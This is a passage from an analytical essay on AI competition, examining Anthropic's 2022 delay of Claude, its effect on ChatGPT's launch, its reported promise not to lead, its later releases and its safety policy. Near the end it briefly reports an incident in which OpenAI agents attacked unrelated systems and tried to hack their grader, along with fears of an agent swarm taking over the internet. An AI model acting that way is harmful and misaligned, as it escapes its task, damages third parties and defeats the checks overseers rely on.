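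Axios (2023) called the paper one source of tension between Altman and the board, while Futurism wrote that the conflict over it seemed to have been the main catalyst. The directors also could not agree with Altman on whom to add to the board, and Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, was angry about a colleague's promotion, which he saw as part of a pattern of Altman setting staff against one another.

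Axios's description fits better. The board's stated reason was that Altman had not been candid, and the paper seems to have given several directors an occasion to compare what he had told each of them. Its assessment of Claude's delay had little to do with that. Still, Altman thought the paper's comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic damaging enough to reprimand a director for it, which suggests that by late 2023 Anthropic's restraint had some value as publicity.

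### Whether the delay was a costly signal

Anthropic clearly gave something up by holding Claude back, but the sacrifice is evidence of its intentions only to the extent that it expected the loss. Brown said the company did not know in 2022 that a chatbot "would be a big deal", and his hosts recalled that ChatGPT's success had surprised OpenAI too. Anthropic had also just raised its second funding round and was in no hurry for revenue. In Perrigo's account, Amodei knew that Claude could bring fame and fortune, which makes the sacrifice larger. If Brown's account is closer to the truth, Anthropic gave up billions of dollars without knowing it, and the size of the loss is weak evidence of how much it would have been willing to lose.

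Anthropic may also have recovered part of the cost. Perrigo reported that many people concerned with AI safety took the delay as a sign that Anthropic put safety ahead of money. Such a reputation helps a company hire researchers and get governments to listen to it. In the paper's terms, this would make the cost at least partly reducible.

A delay is also weaker evidence of caution if an ordinary company would have done the same. Suppose an observer thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be unusually careful or ordinary, and that a careful company would hold such a model back nine times in ten. If an ordinary company would do so one time in ten, the delay should raise the observer's confidence that Anthropic is careful from 50% to 90%. If an ordinary company with 50 staff, no product plan and no means of serving customers would do so six times in ten, that confidence should rise only to 60%.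 These figures are invented, but Brown's testimony about infrastructure makes something like the second case more likely.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how AI developers show good intentions, raises the related problem of how easily a company could fake such a signal. Anthropic could hardly have faked having the model, since outsiders had used it, but the motive would be easy to fake because a company can give any reason for not releasing a model.

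The bigger difficulty with calling the delay a costly signal is that it had no public audience at the time. CSET defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender suffers a penalty if it backs down from a promise or threat. Anthropic made no public promise about Claude in 2022, so it could have released the model at any time without backing down from anything. It told the public about the delay in March 2023, when the delay was over and ChatGPT had been out for more than three months. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* allows that "not all signals are intentional", and the delay fits best in that category, as something people read as a signal afterward.

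Anthropic said nothing about the delay in the summer of 2022, which weakens it as a signal but makes it less likely that the company was seeking credit for caution. A company that wanted credit would have announced that it had a chatbot too powerful to release. OpenAI had done roughly that with GPT-2 in 2019, when several of Anthropic's founders worked there, and some people accused it of seeking publicity. Anthropic's silence would also make sense if the company simply wasn't ready to release.

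Anthropic has since publicly held back a model. In 2026 Daniela Amodei told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business that the company was not yet making its Mythos-class model generally available because it could be used for cyber warfare.

The fact that Anthropic did not announce its 2022 decision matters most for the comparison Amodei prefers, which is to the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players would both do better by cooperating, but each gains by betraying the other. Players who escape the dilemma do so by watching each other over many rounds and rewarding restraint with restraint. OpenAI could not reward a decision it had not been told about. If it heard about Claude by rumour, it would have learned that a rival had a strong chatbot, but not that the rival meant to wait.

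## Whether Anthropic hastened the launch of ChatGPT

Rumours of Anthropic's unreleased chatbot reached OpenAI in November 2022, according to reporters who have interviewed OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT about two weeks later. If the rumours caused the launch, Anthropic helped to start the race that Amodei says he wanted to avoid.

### The order to ship in two weeks

Roose published the earliest detailed account in a *New York Times* column of February 2023, which Khaleej Times republished. His sources were three people with knowledge of the company. He wrote that in mid-November 2022 an OpenAI executive told staff to release a free chatbot in two weeks under the name "Chat with GPT-3.5". The order confused some employees, who had been working all year towards releasing GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots for trying it out. Some executives feared that "rival companies"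 would upstage them with their own chatbots before GPT-4 was out. They also thought that feedback from quickly releasing an older model would help them improve the new one.

He did not say which rivals the executives had in mind. The column mentions Anthropic only near the end, as a start-up trying to raise $300 million. That November, an *Atlantic* article by Hao and Charlie Warzel, based on interviews with ten current and former employees, identified Anthropic as the rival, according to Hendrix (2023) in *The Saga at OpenAI*. Hao's *Empire of AI* describes rumours inside OpenAI that Anthropic was testing a chatbot and would soon release it.

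Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (June 2026), which Daily Sabah also ran, gives the fullest version. Four people told Reuters that Altman ordered staff to fast-track a competing product as soon as he heard about Anthropic's. One group at OpenAI was already building a "super-assistant" on the company's most advanced models, and John Schulman, a co-founder, was working separately on a chat interface. Officials had considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023, but one of the four recalled that the plan suddenly became "we got to ship this in two weeks".

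These accounts agree closely but are not fully independent. Hao worked on two of them, and the same people may have spoken to several reporters, since OpenAI had around 375 employees in early 2023 and few would have known why the executives changed their minds. None of the sources spoke on the record. Roose's column deserves extra weight because he reported both the two-week order and the fear of rivals only about two months after the launch, before the rivalry became a public feud.

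### The reasons OpenAI's leaders have given

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, explained the launch differently in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026). GPT-4 had finished training in about August 2022, and he expected it to change the world. He wanted OpenAI to practise running a chatbot for large numbers of people before GPT-4 was released in March 2023. He expected little from GPT-3.5, since OpenAI had been paying about 200 testers to use the early version.

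A February 2023 *Forbes* article, quoted by Willison (2025), gives another explanation. OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in the autumn to work on tools for particular fields. It reversed course in November because those tools had not caught on among its own staff, and because products such as the image generator Stable Diffusion had set off a burst of activity in AI. This would explain the timing without any influence from Anthropic.

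Almost nobody at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be a sensation. Some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to *The Atlantic*, quoted in Willison (2023). ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, told MIT Technology Review that he knew the odds were against a general-purpose chatbot, though a private trial had given the team some confidence (interview reproduced in the newsletter vaxxfacts).

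Rivalry could have hastened the launch even if OpenAI expected few people to use ChatGPT. Low expectations gave the company less reason to hurry, but executives who saw the launch as a minor experiment would also have needed only a modest reason to bring it forward. Not wanting former colleagues to launch first could have been enough.

OpenAI's desire for feedback and a rehearsal explains why it would release a chatbot before GPT-4, but not why it gave staff two weeks to do it. Both benefits were just as available in October, and a planned rehearsal would not have surprised people who had spent the year preparing for GPT-4. The failure of the specialised tools explains the November timing a little better, but it doesn't create a deadline as a rumour of a competitor's imminent launch would. Brockman was also speaking as the president of Anthropic's main competitor, and would hardly have wanted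 to credit Anthropic with the timing of OpenAI's most famous product.

The motives could easily have all contributed to the launch. According to a summary of The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, Altman pushed for it to beat competitors and to see how people would use the product, although some staff doubted it was ready. Competition probably determined the launch date, and the other reasons made the executives comfortable with it.

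### Court documents and testimony

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company and Altman for allegedly abandoning its non-profit mission. The case went to trial in spring 2026 and produced sworn testimony about ChatGPT's launch. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case. According to one filing, Altman called ChatGPT a "research preview" of existing technology and said the board "had been talking for months" about a chat product. He acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the directors about this release.

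Two OpenAI directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on social media. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reported that Toner repeated this to the jury on 6 May. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of notice, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but Toner, who has no such tie, also described the lack of notice.

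Neither GeekWire's account of the launch nor these reports of the testimony mention Anthropic. This is only weak evidence against the rivalry explanation, because the lawyers were arguing about profit and control and had little reason to ask which competitor Altman was worried about. GeekWire also cautions that the filings are a partial record, chosen to support Musk's case. Still, the reports that name Anthropic rely on anonymous sources, and no one has publicly confirmed them under oath or with an email from the time.

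The case supplies some evidence of what OpenAI had planned instead. An exhibit quoted in TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* describes Altman giving Microsoft's leaders a private demonstration, in August 2022, of a forthcoming "ChatGPT powered by GPT-4". That description was probably written later, because in mid-November staff still knew the product by a different name. But the exhibit is consistent with what Roose and Reuters heard, that OpenAI meant its first big public chatbot to use GPT-4.

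The documents also show pressure unrelated to Anthropic. Mira Murati, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the goal people cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff that Microsoft wanted to see this before investing up to $10 billion more. That gave OpenAI a reason to ship products quickly, although a free chatbot that cost several cents a conversation to run was an unlikely way to reach a revenue target.

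### From Claude to the rush

To conclude that Anthropic hastened the wider race, one has to accept each step in a chain of events.

| Step | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic had a working chatbot in 2022 | Research papers and the memories of outside users | Strong |
| Word of it reached OpenAI | Unnamed OpenAI staff, in several reports | Fairly strong |
| OpenAI launched sooner because of it | The same staff, and the sudden two-week order | Moderate |
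| The launch made other companies hurry | What those companies did in public | Very strong |

OpenAI could easily have heard about Claude. Some people at Y Combinator, which Altman had run until 2019, had tried the chatbot, though nobody has reported that he heard about it through them. The two companies' staff also had many friends in common.

The rumour OpenAI heard seems to have been partly wrong. If it was that Anthropic would soon release its chatbot, none of Anthropic's accounts supports it, and the company did not release Claude until the following March. OpenAI therefore probably hurried to beat a launch that Anthropic had not scheduled. Anthropic could have corrected the rumour by announcing that it would not release its chatbot first, but that would have revealed that it had one, and OpenAI might not have believed the promise.

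The last step, that ChatGPT's launch increased competitive pressure, is the easiest to support. ChatGPT had more than 30 million users within two months. Google declared a "code red" and fast-tracked many of its AI products, and the Chinese company Baidu prepared a chatbot for March. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023 is a weaker example, because GeekWire reports that Microsoft and OpenAI had been negotiating since the previous summer, before ChatGPT launched.

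### How much sooner

The rumours could have affected only the timing of a public release, because OpenAI's models already existed. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman said that GPT-3.5 had finished training at the beginning of 2022 and that his team then worked on a chat assistant for most of the year. Friends and family had been trying it, and the team was already thinking about a public release. GPT-4 was also complete by August.

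If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT when it did, it would most likely have launched a chatbot running on GPT-4 in March 2023, as it had considered. That chatbot would have been more capable than the one OpenAI released, and would probably have caused the same alarm at Google on its first day. The rush would then have begun about 15 weeks later than it did, assuming a mid-March launch.

If the rumours were decisive, they brought the launch forward by 15 weeks. Without them, OpenAI might still have launched GPT-3.5 for feedback and practice, perhaps six weeks later than it did. Or the rumours might have made no difference. If these possibilities have odds of 50%, 30% and 20%, the expected acceleration is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 6, or about nine weeks. The odds are a judgement, and someone who trusts Brockman more than the unnamed staff could reasonably arrive at two or three weeks.

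The true figure could also exceed 15 weeks. GPT-4 might have launched after March if OpenAI had learned less from ChatGPT's users. Schulman recalled that early versions of GPT-4 were impressive but unreliable, and sometimes gave "pretty unhinged outputs". But another company might have launched a popular chatbot before March. Schulman thought that an outside developer able to customise GPT-3.5 could have built something "decently close" to ChatGPT, though not easily.

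Nine weeks is a small part of the time since 2022. An earlier start makes later events happen earlier by roughly the same amount, unless it also changes how fast companies move afterwards. There is no obvious reason why a rush that started in November would be faster than one that started in March.

The hurry may also have made OpenAI less careful. Many OpenAI employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch. Yet developers had been able to use models from the GPT-3.5 family for months, so ChatGPT gave the public easier access to abilities that were already for sale. According to Brockman, OpenAI also kept its long testing period for GPT-4. A slower launch might not have left the directors better informed, since Toner testified that she was already "used to the board not being very informed".

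### What restraint could achieve

In the forum debate that followed Anthropic's statement of its core views in March 2023, long before most of this reporting appeared, one commenter thought the company deserved credit for holding Claude back, since releasing it first would probably have brought investment and publicity. Another replied that word of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees, so it was unclear whether waiting had done much to prevent a race. The second commenter thought there was about a 30% chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in large part because someone there had been impressed by seeing or hearing about a demonstration of Claude.

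Schulman's history counts against that idea as stated, because his team had been building a chat assistant since early 2022, following its earlier work on answering questions. But the commenter was closer to the truth about timing, and four people later described something similar to Reuters.

The commenter who had praised Anthropic answered that both points could be true, and ranked a lab's options by how much they speed up AI development. The best was to build nothing, followed by building a system in complete secrecy, building one that competitors hear about, demonstrating it in public and, worst of all, releasing it. Anthropic fell in the middle of this ranking. The commenter also insisted that releasing ChatGPT was OpenAI's decision, and that without the release the wave of excitement would not have come for a while. A third participant warned against excusing an action just because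 worse ones were available.

OpenAI's executives learned from the rumour that they might not be first, and a lab can convey that without leaking any technical details. Another participant argued that knowing something can be done is most of what a competitor needs in order to copy it, but OpenAI already had a chatbot.

The two sides compared events with different alternatives. If Anthropic had never existed, OpenAI would probably have launched its chatbot some weeks later, so building Claude sped things up. But the rush might have started months earlier if Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, so withholding it slowed things down. Amodei's estimate that the world gained a few months uses only the second comparison. It is a fair measure of his 2022 decision to withhold Claude, but it leaves out the earlier decision to build a chatbot at all.

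Defenders of Anthropic can reply that its research needed a capable assistant and that OpenAI chose how to react. But Anthropic could have studied Claude without putting it in other firms' Slack channels. That might have kept the rumours from starting, though Anthropic would have learned less about how outsiders used Claude.

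## Anthropic's releases since 2023 and its reported promise not to lead

OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic opened Claude to the public on 14 March 2023. Anthropic no longer had an unreleased chatbot ahead of everyone else's, so the question became how hard it would compete. Many people in the safety community expected it to stay close behind the leaders without overtaking them, because they believed it had promised to. In most race models, the pressure comes from the fear that a rival will overtake, so a lab that everyone trusted never to do so would add little pressure, however close it came.

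### What Anthropic wrote and what people heard

The most relevant written passage is in Anthropic's March 2023 statement of core views, where the company said it mostly did not publish its work on stronger models because it did not "wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said that it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier abilities, and that it had begun deploying Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had shrunk.

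Anthropic was describing a single decision here, though a reader could infer a rule that it would release a model only once the public had something nearly as good. Elsewhere in the statement, it said it planned to make "externally legible commitments", but these concerned safety standards for models above a certain level of capability, not its rivals' progress.

Dario Amodei went a little further in two interviews, though his remarks did not rule out taking the lead. In the 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building models far bigger than other organisations' models, and should do its safety work on systems reasonably close to the state of the art. In 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration around ChatGPT, but had done a lot to stay on the frontier once it happened.

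People who talked to Amodei privately remember a firmer position. Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in the first round, came away believing that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen discussed the company's plans with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. As Branwen understood it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its own research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for someone else to raise the standard before catching up. He thought the first two versions of Claude fitted this plan. A critic of the company says that Nishad Singh, one of the FTX executives who invested in the second round, got the same impression, as did some people who were considering jobs at Anthropic.

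In 2023, a commenter on *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* reported that someone at the company had recently described a similar strategy of staying "near the front of the pack" so that its research would be relevant, but not at the front, to avoid accelerating a race. The commenter found this plausible but noted that when Anthropic began deploying Claude, it seemed to be ahead of anything the public could use.

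These recollections agree on what was said, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, but the dates are less clear. Nobody has said when Moskovitz had his conversation, and Branwen had his after both early funding rounds had closed. The assurances may have kept supporters friendly without bringing in any of the early money.

### Whether it was a promise

Anthropic's staff have mostly denied that there was a commitment. A researcher who joined in 2023 had tried to understand the company's strategy beforehand and never concluded that it would refuse to advance the state of the art. He described the strategy as thinking carefully about when to release models, and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety work. Other employees told a critic that staying off the frontier might have been a priority in practice a couple of years earlier, but had never been an explicit policy. A commenter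 reported that a staff member had called the idea widespread in 2022, but the researcher who joined in 2023 disputed that account.

After Claude 3 came out in March 2024, a forum member asked Anthropic whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. By that person's account, Anthropic said it had no such policy and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art at release. This is good evidence of Anthropic's position in 2024, but it doesn't show what Amodei told people in 2022.

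The same forum member thought the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 followed an entirely different logic. In it, Anthropic wrote that it would not count other companies' language models when judging how much danger its own added, so it could not use a rival's reckless release to justify one of its own. This is stricter than the rule Branwen described, under which Anthropic may release a model once a rival has, but looser in that it lets Anthropic go first with any model it considers safe. In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its pledge to delay dangerous development, and the policy again took rivals into account. The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026) called the change one of the industry's most dramatic policy shifts yet.

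One defender thought that rationalists tend to hear a statement of present intentions as a solemn vow. He suggested they imagine each such statement beginning with an admission that plans rarely work and that the speaker is making things up as he goes along. On that reading, someone could still join Anthropic because its leaders currently felt it would be good not to push the frontier, but that is a much weaker reason than a commitment. He also objected that people had taken one line of a blog post and even written a song about it.

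Others replied that it was strange for so many people to get the same mistaken impression from several employees over several years, when the mistake helped the company, and that Anthropic could have corrected it with one sentence on its website. This is a persuasive criticism of the company's silence, but it doesn't make what employees said in conversation a binding commitment.

No one has produced a written commitment not to lead, and given how hard critics have looked, there probably wasn't one. But Amodei very likely told several people in 2022 about a real strategy of not leading, and at least two of them understood it as a policy. The general impression in the safety community was of an even firmer commitment, and that impression helped Anthropic recruit. The strategy seems to have lapsed between the employee's remark in early 2023 and the release of Claude 3 a year later, and the company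 never announced the change.

### The pitch to investors in 2023

Anthropic was meanwhile presenting more ambitious plans to new investors. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a pitch deck in which the company planned to spend about $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the strongest then available. Such a model might not have led the field when it was finished, because rivals were also improving quickly. But Anthropic also wrote in the deck that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", which is harder to reconcile with staying behind.

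Branwen saw no contradiction, arguing that a company can train the best model without releasing it. Its unreleased improvements would still discourage newcomers, because it could respond to any challenger by cutting prices or releasing the next version. Branwen also suggested that "anyone" might have meant new entrants and not OpenAI. A critic doubted that investors would give billions to a company that had committed to never selling a better product than its main competitor. Branwen replied that OpenAI had raised even more while telling investors to regard their money as something like a donation.

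His defence shows that the two messages could both have been true. But it doesn't do much to answer the concern about competitive pressure, since a rumour of an unreleased chatbot had been enough to alarm OpenAI in 2022. To avoid adding pressure, a lab that trained the best models and sold only the second-best would have had to keep the best ones secret.

### Claude against the best rival of the day

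| Release | Date | Main comparison at the time | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | March 2023 | GPT-4 | Behind |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | GPT-4 | Behind, except in how much text it could take in |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo | Ahead of the first, about level with the second |
| Computer use | October 2024 | No similar product on sale from OpenAI or Google | First |
| Claude Code | February 2025 | Assistants that suggested code inside an editor | First of its kind from a frontier lab |
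| Claude Opus 4.8 | On sale by June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Ahead on a leading coding test |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | First in an independent ranking |

Claude 2 fits the second-best strategy. It was clearly weaker than GPT-4, except that it could read about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, the length of a novel, compared with about 32,000 for the largest version of GPT-4.

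With Claude 3, Anthropic announced that its largest model, Opus, outperformed its peers on most common tests. The figures it published alongside were these:

| Test | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 50.4% | 35.7% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 60.1% | 52.9% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 84.9% | 67.0% |

The comparison used a year-old version of GPT-4. Anthropic acknowledged in a note that engineers had reported higher scores for the newer GPT-4 Turbo with carefully tuned prompts. On MATH, GPT-4 Turbo scored about 68%, well above Opus.

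One critic argued that if Claude 3 did not beat its peers, the marketing was misleading, and if it did, Anthropic had misled the people who thought it would not push the frontier. A defender replied that releasing a model comparable to one OpenAI had released a year earlier was consistent with staying behind. The benchmark figures support the defender, since the only large gain over both OpenAI models was on GPQA. But Anthropic itself apparently claimed the lead, and competitors and customers had to respond to that claim. Some defenders also argued that the company was drawing investment away from less careful labs, but investors have since found large sums for all of them, which counts against this argument.

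After that, Anthropic was no longer a follower. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 solved 69.2% of SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding software engineering tasks, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the same month, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said the company was in "pole position", largely because of its early focus on business customers, but warned that the lead could be fleeting.

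Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had a difficult summer, when people disliked several of its models, including Opus 4.8, and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. A model can evidently lead on a benchmark and still disappoint its users. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

### How rivals responded

The order of releases suggests that Anthropic may have put pressure on its competitors. Claude reached 100,000 tokens of context in May 2023. OpenAI announced a GPT-4 that could read 128,000 six months later, and Anthropic reached 200,000 two weeks after that. In October 2024, Anthropic introduced computer use, which let Claude look at a screen, move the cursor and type. OpenAI released its own version, Operator, three months later. In February 2025, Anthropic previewed Claude Code, a command-line tool that reads, edits and runs code.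 OpenAI released a similar tool after seven weeks and Google after four months.

OpenAI was working on Operator well before Anthropic released its competing product, although Operator came out later. The Information had reported in February 2024, eight months before Anthropic's release, that OpenAI was building software to operate people's devices for them. Anthropic may have affected when Operator came out, but it hardly affected whether OpenAI built it.

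Imitation is more likely with the command-line tools, since they had the same unusual form and appeared soon after. But OpenAI had been building models for programming since 2021, and independent developers had already written command-line coding tools.

The time between two companies' releases helps show whether one prompted the other. Training a large model takes months, so a company that responds to a rival's release within days or weeks must already have had its model. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new coding models within minutes of each other. Neither could have trained its model in response to the other's, but either could have chosen its release date because of the other's, perhaps cutting short the last round of testing. A gap of six months or more is long enough for a company to train a model in response, but also for many other causes to have played a part.

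The order of releases can therefore rule out an explanation more easily than it can confirm one. Showing that Anthropic caused a rival to act requires evidence from inside that company.

There is some evidence that Anthropic has put pressure on its competitors. In March 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was cutting back its side projects to concentrate on coding and business customers. Fidji Simo, who ran its products, had told staff that Anthropic's success should be a wake-up call. This is stronger evidence than the timing of releases because an executive gave the reason herself, although executives also use competitors to motivate people for changes they already wanted. Google has had a similar effect. When Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025 and delayed other products to improve ChatGPT, he was responding mainly to Google's Gemini 3.

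Coding is an awkward field for Anthropic to push a rival into, because AI that writes software also helps to build the next AI. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of this effect, and that it might outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. If competition from Claude Code led OpenAI to put more effort into coding, Anthropic contributed to the acceleration that its chief executive now warns about. OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to automate programming, so Anthropic probably made the shift happen sooner.

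### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic held back a model for the second time. According to *The Deferral Trap*, a paper on AI governance, the company published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which its internal documents described as its most capable model yet, but did not release the model to the public. Anthropic had concluded that the model's skill at cyberattacks made a broad release irresponsible. It gave selected technology partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could prepare before less responsible developers had equivalent models. Anthropic's trustees reportedly favoured the restriction.

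Anthropic's stated reason for holding back Mythos is much firmer than its reasons for delaying Claude in 2022. Anthropic gave it at the time, in a document outsiders could examine, and it concerned a specific danger of misuse. The founders explained the 2022 delay only months or years later, and their accounts did not quite match. Amodei treated ChatGPT's launch as permission to release Claude, but a rival's release of an equally dangerous model would not make Mythos harmless.

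Anthropic made no public statement about its plans in 2022, so OpenAI had only a rumour to go on, whereas in 2026 everyone learned at once that the model existed and that the public would not get it. A similar disclosure in 2022 might have calmed OpenAI, but learning that a rival has a much stronger model could also make competitors hurry. A week later OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its own model for security work, and limited it to vetted users. The timing looks like a response, but OpenAI already ran a programme giving trusted security workers special access, so it may only have brought forward something it had planned.

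Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises it. But a public announcement exposes Anthropic to embarrassment if it changes course without a good reason, which the first delay did not.

In 2022, Anthropic had no product and did not know that a chatbot would be popular. When it restricted its best model in April 2026, it had many large business customers who would presumably have paid for that model, so it knew roughly how much revenue it was giving up. But it may not have been able to serve all of them. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported the company's admission that it had previously underestimated how much computing power it needed. If chips were short that spring, the restriction cost Anthropic less than the demand suggests, much as its lack of infrastructure in 2022 reduces the credit it deserves for its restraint that year.

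Anthropic later loosened the restriction. By November it was selling a safeguarded version of its strongest model, Fable 5.2, to anyone, with limits on some uses, and reserving only Mythos 5.2 for organisations that apply. This is a reasonable way to deal with misuse, but it does little about racing, because a lab can use a model it hasn't released to speed up its own work. Anthropic's staff could use the most capable version throughout, and Nolan quoted the company telling investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research.

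### The prospectus and slowing down

Three and a half years after writing that it did not wish to hasten AI progress, Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 prospectus that its success will depend largely on building the best frontier models. Mills drew attention to the prospectus's warning that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, because shareholders may sue over one they left out. Anthropic's risk factors run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. The warning alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone at the company expects safety work to fall behind. However, Anthropic did disclose that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests.

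The sentence about success is more informative because it describes how the company intends to make money, which is incompatible with a plan to sell only second-best models.

By then Anthropic had also started to argue for slowing down. In June, after confidentially filing a draft of the prospectus and raising $65 billion, it wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). The slowdown Amodei called for in September did not include a halt to training. He was worried by the speed of progress and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

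*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that leaders of other large AI companies backed him within two days. Rivals had rarely responded so fast to anything Anthropic did, but agreeing with an essay did not commit them to any action.

Amodei proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed itself to only the first, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, with governments helping where the law prevents this, and the third was for democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Mowshowitz found the same position in the prospectus, in which Anthropic would accept the evaluators on its own but the rest had to apply to the whole industry. A lab that slowed down alone would sacrifice a great deal, but in Gan's race model,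 one lab in three that nearly stopped its capability research would still achieve about a quarter of what a rule binding all three would. That result weakens the usual defence of Anthropic's position, which is that a lab that slows down alone only gives up its place.

He also defended his earlier opposition to a pause. He argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from extra time with them. If he is right, any acceleration Anthropic caused in its early years did less harm than its critics think, because researchers lost time that would not have been very useful. But laws and public understanding take time to develop, and that work doesn't require a powerful model, so any acceleration also left legislators less time.

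In November, Amodei (2026) conceded the critics' central point. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company can pull others towards better practices more strongly when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He said Anthropic had tried to manage this tension for six years and had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He thought the record vindicated the strategy as a whole. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but said he would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He now proposed laws that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

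This is very different from the strategy Branwen described in 2022, in which Anthropic would stay in second place partly to avoid accelerating others. Amodei now considers influence worth that risk. He may be right, but he is the person best placed to gain from that conclusion, and he offered it within weeks of Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic's finances will make it harder to slow down. Mills put its commitments to buy computing at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal 11 or 12 years of sales at that rate. The company expects revenue to grow far beyond that rate and has $131 billion in hand. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and a default on certain obligations could trigger other defaults. An industry-wide agreement to slow down would protect Anthropic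 from losing ground to its rivals, but the company would still owe the payments, and customers may buy less if the models improve more slowly. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) advised investors to find out whether the people who can pause a release would keep that authority after a missed revenue target.

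## Whether rivals copied Anthropic's safety commitments

Anthropic promised to pause in set circumstances in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023, and dropped the promise in February 2026. When accused of making the race worse, the founders reply that a careful competitor pulls others towards better practice, which Anthropic calls a "race to the top". The RSP is the main evidence for this claim.

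### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) covered only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs.

| Level | Which models belong there |
|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Models that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program |
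| ASL-2 | Models with early signs of dangerous abilities, including Claude 2 and probably its rivals |
| ASL-3 | Models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of copying themselves without human help |
| ASL-4 | Left undefined, with a promise to define it before training an ASL-3 model |

Each level required certain protections. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to be secure enough that criminals or terrorists were unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Before Anthropic could release the model, experts had to spend dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying and failing to get seriously harmful help from it. If its models needed protections that weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training or delay release until the protections were in place.

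Anthropic planned to test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It aimed to design the tests to trigger while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective computing power short of dangerous capabilities. A model that narrowly avoided triggering them could then grow fourfold before the next round and still be below the dangerous level.

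Anthropic allowed itself one exception, an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. An ordinary competitor pulling ahead did not qualify. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

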